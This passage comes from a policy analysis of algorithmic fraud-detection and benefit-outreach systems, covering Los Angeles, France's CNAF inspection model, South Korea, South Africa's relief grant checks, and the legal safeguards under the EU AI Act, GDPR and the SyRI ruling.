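The share missed was 56% for Black people, 63% for white people and 65% for Hispanic people. The lab did not correct this difference, reasoning that discrimination has historically put Black residents at greater risk of homelessness. In a fraud model, the same pattern would mean that investigators caught a larger share of Black people who had committed fraud than of white or Hispanic people who had, and the same argument would hardly be acceptable.

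The list also included people whom other services had not reached. Of the 10,672 people on it in 2019, only 42 were enrolled in the county's other prevention programmes. This is partly because the model excludes people who have recently used homelessness services, while most of the other programmes accept them.

### Why the early results may mislead

Between May 2022 and February 2023 the unit tried to reach 1,620 people from the list and enrolled 335. The other 1,285 could not be found, turned out to be ineligible or said no. Over the next 18 months, 1.8% of the enrolled group entered a shelter or had contact with a street outreach team, compared with 6.2% of the others after adjusting for differences in their records. The researchers report this difference as a 71% reduction.

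That result is based on about six people in the enrolled group. On a broader measure, any record of homelessness in county data, the figures were 26.6% and 30.9%, a relative difference of 14% that could be due to chance. The model predicts this broader measure, and the trial will also use it.

The groups differed from the start. Of the people who enrolled, 65% were women, compared with 46% of the others, and fewer had been arrested for serious offences. The researchers could adjust for these recorded differences but not for anything missing from the records. They give the example of someone who is being evicted, who is harder to reach by phone and also more likely to become homeless. Because of such cases, the group that did not enrol would do worse even if the programme had no effect.

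Blackwell and colleagues tried to get round this. The unit had assigned people to caseworkers at random, apart from matching families and Spanish speakers to specialists. Some caseworkers enrolled more people than others, and the people assigned to them had better outcomes. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence. But a caseworker who is good at persuading people to enrol may also be good at negotiating with landlords, so it is unclear whether the programme or the caseworker's other skills improved the outcomes.

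Even if the full difference of 4.3 percentage points in homelessness were real, the unit would have to enrol about 23 people to prevent one case, at a cost of roughly $285,000. Participants also benefit in other ways, since the money pays for food and clears debts whether or not they would have lost their homes. But about seven in ten people on the list would not have become homeless within 18 months even without help. Flagging them wrongly harms nobody directly, but it is expensive and fills places that other people could have had.

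In a randomised trial that began in February 2023, staff contact one group from the high-risk list and leave a comparison group alone. About 35% of the people contacted enrol, so if enrolling cut homelessness by 10 percentage points, the rate in the contacted group would be only 3.5 points lower than in the comparison group. The researchers therefore needed about 1,000 enrolments, then 18 months to follow people up, so they expect results in 2027 at the earliest.

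The trial will show whether the help works for people the model selects, but not whether the model selects them better than a caseworker or a simple rule would.

### France: a model for inspections

France's family benefits offices, known as CAFs, pay 13.8 million households. In 2011, CNAF, which oversees them, tried using data mining to choose claims for inspection, and it extended the method nationally in 2012, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. A study of non-take-up that CNAF also published in 2012 found that, in late 2010, 68% of the people eligible only for the part of the minimum income that topped up low wages were not receiving it.

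CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the current version of the inspection model, which estimates the chance that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. CNAF trained it on 12,000 files that staff had checked at random, of which 18% had such an overpayment. Random selection avoids the selective labels that distort American tax audits and Amsterdam's model. CNAF also keeps the model fixed for several years, so the results of its own inspections do not feed back into it.

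The model is a logistic regression, in which each feature multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed number. Receiving more than €250 a month of the Prime d'activité, the top-up for low-paid workers, multiplies the odds by 2.7, which would raise a 10% chance to about 23%. The developers left out nationality, sex, address and past inspections, but kept income and the benefits a household receives, which closely reflect how poor it is.

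One feature could flag claimants for correcting mistakes in their pre-filled income declarations, as CNAF asks them to do. If someone lowers the figure by more than €150 a month in at least two declarations and no specialist has checked the change, the model multiplies the odds by 2.9. CNAF told its ethics committee that such corrections are rare and usually wrong. But a worker whose employer keeps reporting too high a wage would have to choose between losing benefit and risking an inspection.

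### Why the model looks only for overpayments

Members of the ethics committee raised this question in October 2025, since claimants can be underpaid as well as overpaid. The minutes, CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), record the reply that claimants or staff eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. Underpaid claimants have a reason to complain, so inspectors achieve more by looking for errors that nobody reports.

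This is a better argument than most agencies offer, and it rests on random checks, but it covers only existing claimants, not people who never apply. A correction that takes two years is also of limited use to a family that needed the money for rent. Several members wanted the committee to discuss non-take-up as the necessary counterpart to finding overpayments, and CNAF agreed to put access to benefits on the December agenda.

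CNAF uses its records to find people who are missing out on benefits. According to a footnote in its description of the model, it targets campaigns on access to benefits, notably the Prime d'activité. This may not involve a second predictive model, because a simple filter on income and family size could produce such a list. Some years earlier, the government said in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale that it had considered using data mining to reduce non-take-up and decided that it was not the best solution. It feared that people invited to apply and then refused would be discouraged from claiming in future.

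That risk is real, but the government was much less cautious about inspections. Of 4 million checks in 2021, 740,000 found an overpayment and 351,000 found money owed to the claimant, according to another answer published by the Assemblée nationale. At least 2.9 million found neither. A needless inspection is worse for most people than a needless letter, so the government should have tolerated more error in sending letters than in choosing whom to inspect.

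| | Choosing claims to inspect | Finding people missing a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Large, lasting overpayments | New claims, notably for the Prime d'activité |
| Scale | Monthly scores for all claimants; 166,000 inspections in 2024 | Targeted campaigns; no national total known |
| Inputs | Up to 17 features covering income, family and benefits | Records CNAF already holds |
| What follows | A request for documents or a home visit | Typically an email or a text |
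| Legal challenge | Before the Conseil d'État since October 2024 | None known |

Most checks are automatic corrections, and the inspection model accounts for less than 1% of the total. But it leads to nearly half of all on-the-spot visits, the most intrusive kind of check. As an indication of the campaigns' scale, one local CAF office's *bilan marketing de janvier à mi mai* lists 46 in four and a half months of 2025, six of them about access to benefits and 17 on behalf of partner organisations.

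### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations challenged the scoring system in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In a brief published by ANAS, an association of social workers, they argue that it discriminates against women because it targets lone parents. Lone parents are over-represented among people with high scores, according to CNAF's figures. CNAF argues that they more often receive benefits with complicated declarations, and that finding overpayments is a legitimate aim.

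Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that CNAF had released the source code five days earlier, and that an internal 2025 study acknowledged discriminatory effects. The digital rights group wants the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no judgment seems to have appeared by November. That month the group began a separate case over inspections that CAFs carry out at the request of the police, which La Quadrature du Net (2026) puts at several thousand a year.

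CNAF replaced the model in January 2026, while the case was pending. The change may not settle the dispute, because the ethics committee saw little difference between the groups selected by the old and new versions.

An open letter published by Romeurope (2024), a group that defends the rights of Roma people, called for an order requiring CNAF to give up risk scores and use its checks to advise people about their entitlements instead. CNAF's critics do not object to it using its records to find people.

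### Staff and money behind the lists

South Korea sends its teams far more names than they can handle thoroughly, while Los Angeles helps a small part of its list intensively. South Korea's lists had 1.2 million people in 2022, or 95.3 per official, which implies about 12,700 officials. If each official had 15 cases at a time and kept them for four months, as in Los Angeles, they could help about 570,000 people a year, less than half the total, even with no other work. The Los Angeles unit spent $8.6 million in 2023-24 and would need about $130 million a year to enrol everyone on a list of 10,672, counting each person as a separate household.

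More staff time also seems to have improved results in Los Angeles without any change to the model's purpose. The unit created a specialist outreach team, wrote to people who did not answer the phone and asked other county workers who knew them to help. It also phoned once a week instead of every three days, which staff found easier to keep up and felt made the calls seem less like a scam. Enrolment rose from 21% to 35%. In a similar pilot in Seoul's Gwanak district, which began in June 2026, team leaders in four neighbourhoods review each household again after the first consultation (Herald Business' *Gwanak-gu Launches 'Double Check' Pilot to Catch Every At-Risk Household* (2026)). These changes fit the earlier theoretical finding that extra capacity usually helps more than better prediction.

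Pre-filled declarations should soon free some inspectors' time in France by preventing many of the errors they used to look for. CNAF expects to use that time mainly for inspections chosen by the model and for serious fraud. It could use some of it for the entitlement meetings that raised take-up among job seekers, although the social ministry's statistics office found that a third of the awards resulting from those meetings had lapsed within six months (DREES, 2020).

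## Safeguards for each kind of system

The French court has not yet ruled on CNAF's inspection model, but legislators and judges elsewhere have limited how agencies may use claimants' records. Most of these limits concern refusals and accusations, so they suit fraud detection better than outreach.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) sets its strictest duties, short of a ban, for "high-risk" systems, including any AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's exemption for fraud detection applies only to a separate entry on credit scores, so welfare agencies cannot use it. An agency that builds a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its data for bias, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. A public body that uses one must also assess its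 effect on fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes a program that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk even if a caseworker makes the decision, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also reports that human involvement does not affect the classification under the Commission's draft guidelines. DWP's assurance that a person always makes the final decision would therefore not keep its advances model out of the high-risk category if Britain were still in the EU.

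The high-risk rules only partly cover outreach. The Commission treats a system that invites people to health screening as high-risk if it checks whether they are eligible, but not if it only identifies people who need preventive care. The second kind becomes high-risk if officials use its results to prioritise or exclude people. A list like South Korea's might therefore count as high-risk, because staff visit the households on it and not others. An agency that calculates exactly what people are missing would face heavier duties than one that sends out vague letters, although the calculation is more useful to claimants. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the guidelines as a draft open to consultation, so these boundaries may change.

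The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. If a public body's system is already in use by then, the body has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design. CNAF introduced its current inspection model in January 2026 and could run it for four and a half years before the duties apply.

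The Act may not cover simple programs. It defines AI as a system that infers its outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. It would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging, and it might not cover a filter that picks out low-income families to receive a letter.

### Data protection and SyRI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers simple programs as well as AI, whether they search welfare records for fraud or for eligible claimants. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Governments can pass laws that allow such decisions with suitable safeguards. The rule clearly matters for an automatic suspension or refusal, but hardly for a letter about an unclaimed benefit.

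An agency can try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the computer suggests. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score relies heavily on it. The ruling may help explain why the Dutch regulator accepted the childcare model in 2020, when a caseworker reviewed each high score, but in 2025 wanted the tax authority's selection tools tested against Article 22.

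In Britain, a 1998 law lets computers make benefit decisions but presumes that a person is responsible for them, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. Claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British form of Article 22, so agencies may now leave more decisions to computers, provided they tell people and let them contest the result before a human.

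Under the GDPR, an organisation also cannot reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, unless the person consents or a law permits it. An agency that already pays Ruth Carey could argue that telling her about another benefit is compatible with the reason it holds her records. It would have a weaker case for searching the tax records of people who have never claimed anything. Legislators have often permitted such reuse for fraud checks, and could do the same for outreach.

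Lawmakers cannot authorize fraud-detection systems on any terms they like, as the case of SyRI showed. This Dutch system let national agencies and municipalities combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, debt and housing records, and run a risk model on them to look for fraud. The government kept the model secret and did not routinely tell people that it had flagged them. Civil rights groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

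The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But nobody outside the government could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. This was a particular concern because officials had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal.

The SyRI judgment concerned only fraud detection, but the right to private life also protects people on an outreach list. South Korea's search for people who may need help uses 47 kinds of data, far more than SyRI. A European government could justify such a search more easily than a fraud search because it leads to an offer of help, but keeping the model secret would be unwise after the SyRI judgment.

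### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 who have almost no income. People have to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then looks for their names in government databases and checks their bank accounts every month. It refuses anyone who received more than R624 that month, and it has counted gifts, loans and money held for relatives as income.

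In the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala ruled that the database check and the bank check were both unconstitutional. All parties accepted that the databases were out of date, so people could fail because they were still listed under a student aid scheme they had left. The government argued that applicants should correct their own records, which the judge called absurd. In its own reports, SASSA had described the bank check as a blunt instrument. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence, so someone refused because of a loan could not prove it was a loan. The government conceded that this appeal process was too narrow.

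The judge agreed that the government needs safeguards when it pays out public money, but said they must be fair and officials cannot use them to exclude eligible people to save money. In his view, officials had done this, since the government estimated that 18.3 million people had insufficient means but budgeted for 10.5 million. After the government introduced stricter rules in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. The checks cannot account for the whole fall, because the same rules cut the income limit from R595 to R350.

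The state appealed, which suspended the ruling, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the case with the campaign group #PayTheGrants, says the Treasury has meanwhile pressed SASSA to extend similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people.

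The ruling covers eligibility checks on people who apply. The state defended these checks partly as fraud control. The ruling would let people without a smartphone apply at an office, but it does not require the government to look for eligible people who have not applied.

### Matching safeguards to errors

These laws prohibit some of the worst practices but leave most of the details to agencies. The table matches the main errors to the safeguards that would limit them.

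| What goes wrong | Fraud detection | Outreach and automatic payment |
|---|---|---|
| The records are wrong or old | A second source before anyone contacts the claimant | Checks on amounts before the first payment |
| The person does not reply | Payments continue for a set time, and the agency must prove any debt | Staff follow up by phone or in person |
| The agency reaches the wrong decision | Reasons and a quick appeal | No recovery of money the agency paid by mistake, and a right to decline |
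| The system misses people | Checks on a random control group | A count of eligible people missed |
| Some groups suffer more errors | Error rates by group | The same, including people missed |
| Officials reuse the data | A published legal basis | A published legal basis, and a bar on using the lists for investigations |
| Nobody is in charge when results are bad | A named official with the power to stop the system | The same |

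Checking flagged claims against a second source often saves more than it costs. Suppose a model flags 1,000 claims, of which 200 are overpaid. A caseworker compares each with payroll records, which clears 60% of the correct claims and, by mistake, 5% of the overpaid ones. That leaves 190 overpaid claims and 320 correct ones, so precision rises from 20% to 37%. If the comparison costs £5 and a full review costs £50, the agency spends £5,000 and saves £24,500 on the 490 reviews it no longer needs. It also misses ten overpayments, worth £13,500 at the average DWP recorded for Universal Credit. The net saving is £6,000, and the agency does not contact 480 people whose claims are correct.

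Agencies should keep paying existing claimants until they have had time to reply, as HMRC now does for Child Benefit. Since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, Americans have had a constitutional right to a hearing before the government cuts their benefits. The rule needs adapting for new claims, because there is no payment to continue and a fraudster may disappear with the first payment. An agency could delay that payment for a few days, then pay unless an official has found evidence against that particular claim.

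If the claimant doesn't respond, the agency should ask the employer or bank for records, as Australian officials did before Robodebt. Silence after a reminder can justify stopping future payments, provided the agency restores them with arrears if the person gets in touch. Silence isn't evidence of what someone earned three years ago, so the agency should never base a debt on it. Penalties need stronger evidence still, because they depend on intent. Michigan used its fraud system to demand penalties of 400%, and Gilman reports that an audit later found 93% of its accusations wrong. The design of the system's notices also led people to admit to fraud inadvertently.

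Gilman argues that individual hearings cannot fix errors on this scale. A claimant who wins an appeal gets their money back, but the program keeps making the same mistake with other claimants. An agency that loses an appeal because of a fault in its program should therefore have to search for other cases affected by the same fault. Agencies should also decide before launching a program which results would make them stop it, as Amsterdam did by setting goals for Smart Check.

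### Letters and payments that nobody requested

People will be reluctant to answer a letter about an unclaimed benefit if they think the agency may use their reply against them. The law that authorises outreach should therefore forbid officials from using outreach lists or scores to choose whom to investigate. The GDPR's limit on reusing personal data is not enough, because a later law could permit the reuse.

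The bar cannot cover everything. If Ruth accepts an invitation to apply for another benefit and mentions on the form that her partner moved in last year, the agency cannot keep paying her Universal Credit as a single parent. But it could treat what she wrote as a voluntary correction and charge no penalty.

Automatic payments carry a different risk, because one mistake in the program can affect thousands of households. Suppose a program pays 200,000 households and overpays 3% of them by £30 a month. The mistake would cost £2.16 million a year. Checking 1,000 awards by hand before launch, at £10 each, would cost £10,000 and probably find about 30 errors.

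If the agency finds the mistake only after paying, it should bear the loss, unless the person knew the money was not theirs. In Britain, by contrast, DWP can recover Universal Credit overpayments that it caused itself. Taxpayers do end up paying for the mistake when the agency bears the loss, which is the usual objection, but only the agency can fix the program, and it has less reason to do so if it can collect the money from claimants.

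A right to decline is easier to provide. The GDPR already lets people object, on grounds relating to their situation, when a public body processes their data for a task in the public interest. If a benefit brings charges or obligations, the agency should go further and wait for the person to accept.

Outreach also needs enough staff to handle the replies, and a way to estimate how many people it misses. Suppose a model gives 100,000 people a low score and nobody contacts them. If staff visit 500 of them, chosen at random, and find 10 in need, then about 2% of the group, or 2,000 people, are probably in need. The true number could be from about 1,000 to 3,600. This estimate is imprecise, but 500 visits would add little even to the workload of South Korea's teams.

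### Human review, explanations and fairness tests

Agencies mention human review more than any other safeguard, but it can easily become routine approval of the computer's flags. An official who has to clear 150 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has three minutes for each. An agency can test whether reviewers are judging cases by mixing in claims that experts have confirmed as correct. If reviewers refuse many of these, their agreement with the computer's other flags is weak evidence that those flags are right. DWP's practice of mixing in low-risk requests, without telling caseworkers which they are, makes such a test possible.

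An explanation may not help a claimant prove anything. In Stewart's example, someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 knows why the agency acted, but cannot check the score or produce evidence against it. A record is much more useful than a score. If DWP tells Ruth that her claim shows "unusual income", she can only deny it, but if it identifies a £600 deposit on 3 March, she can show the messages in which her brother promised to repay a loan.

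Stewart also proposes letting people rerun the system with changed details to see whether the outcome changes. Ruth could then find out whether the deposit had triggered the flag. Fraudsters could also learn what to hide this way, so Stewart suggests limiting access in sensitive fields to licensed representatives. That is reasonable for a risk model, but for simple data matching, it would take less work to show people the two records that disagree.

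Fairness tests need data that agencies often lack and are reluctant to collect. The Dutch benefits office broke the law by keeping unnecessary records of second nationalities, but an agency without such data cannot measure whether it flags some nationalities more often. The new Article 4a of the amended AI Act lets agencies use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, and requires them to delete it afterwards. Agencies that only use a high-risk system built by someone else, or whose system is not classed as high-risk, may run such tests but do not have to.

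The agency must also not share this sensitive data with anyone else. It may be easier to send the list of flagged people to the national statistics office, which often has census data on people's ethnicity, and get back only the error rates.

Small agencies may not have enough cases to tell whether flags are less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose flags are right 25% of the time for one group and 20% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an agency would need outcomes for about 1,100 flagged people in each group. A national agency can collect these in weeks, but a town that flags 300 people a year would need at least seven years. Towns that use the same model could pool their results.

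### Cost, delay and secrecy

The state made the strongest form of the argument about cost in the South African appeal, where its lawyers warned of "administrative paralysis" if people had to replace the automated process, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. About 15 million people are on the system and 8.5 million are paid, so there could be up to 6.5 million refusals a month. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 540,000 hours, the work of some 3,600 full-time staff.

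The objection is strong against reviewing every refusal, but the agency could spend less by approving people automatically and having staff review only the refusals that applicants dispute with evidence. If one in ten did so, about 360 staff could handle the disputes. The court's order on applications would not abolish the online system either. The claimants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, told the judges that the order gives new applicants who cannot apply online another way to apply.

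The Treasury also said that the relief the claimants wanted would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. Most of that would pay for larger grants and a higher income limit rather than fairer checks. Brickhill replied that a government that wants fewer recipients should change the criteria openly. This is the better argument, because ministers would then decide whom to exclude, whereas a faulty check excludes anyone with an outdated record.

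Delay is a more serious problem when criminals are involved. Gilman, who is critical of fraud algorithms, accepts an official estimate that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion of American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total. Organised groups using stolen identities took much of this money. Waiting a month for such a group to reply would be foolish. But agencies can stop most identity theft by checking claimants' identities before the first payment. The safeguards for established claimants can stay in place, with an exception for specific evidence of fraud, such as 40 unrelated households sharing one bank account.

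Agencies also fear that openness will help fraudsters. An official who tells a claimant which wage record looks wrong reveals little, since a person with a second job already knows about it. Telling a gang that 40 claims share an account would reveal more, so a judge or another independent official could allow the agency to delay giving its reasons for a short time.

The argument for secrecy is weakest for totals, such as how many people a model flags and how often it is wrong about each group, because publishing them doesn't tell anyone how to avoid a flag. Regulators can examine the remaining details in confidence. British practice falls well short of this. According to Counsel, the Public Law Project's register listed nine automated tools in welfare administration in September 2025, with six rated low for transparency and three medium.

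### Should one system report both overpayments and underpayments?

Gilman argues that agencies should replace the presumption of fraud with a "support-first" model. They could start by using every review of an existing claim to check both what the claimant owes and what the claimant is owed. On DWP's estimates for Universal Credit, a reviewer who checked for both could correct around 31 claims in 100 instead of 21, if few claims are both overpaid and missing money. The claimant is already on the phone, so the extra questions about rent and other benefits would take little time.

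CNAF responds that underpaid people usually correct the error themselves. That is a reason to spend more of the inspectors' time on overpayments, but not to ignore underpayments that a computer could find in records the agency already holds. The agency should probably score the two kinds of error separately, because they leave different traces. A single model trained to find any error would mostly learn to find the more common kind.

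How a team's success is measured matters more than how many models it uses. Suppose a team finds £1 million of overpayments and £400,000 of underpayments. If its target is net savings, its result is £600,000, and it would have scored higher by not looking for underpayments. If managers add the two sums instead, as American states do when they calculate their food aid error rate, the result is £1.4 million and the team has a reason to look for both.

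Under current British law, DWP could reclaim all of an overpayment from Ruth but would generally pay her no arrears for a rent increase she had not reported. Parliament could at least require DWP to pay arrears when it already held the missing information, such as an award of another DWP benefit.

People who have never claimed benefits need a system separate from fraud detection, since a joint one would expose them to investigators simply because they might be owed money. An agency can use the same tax records to find fraud and to find eligible people if it keeps separate lists and gives them to different staff.
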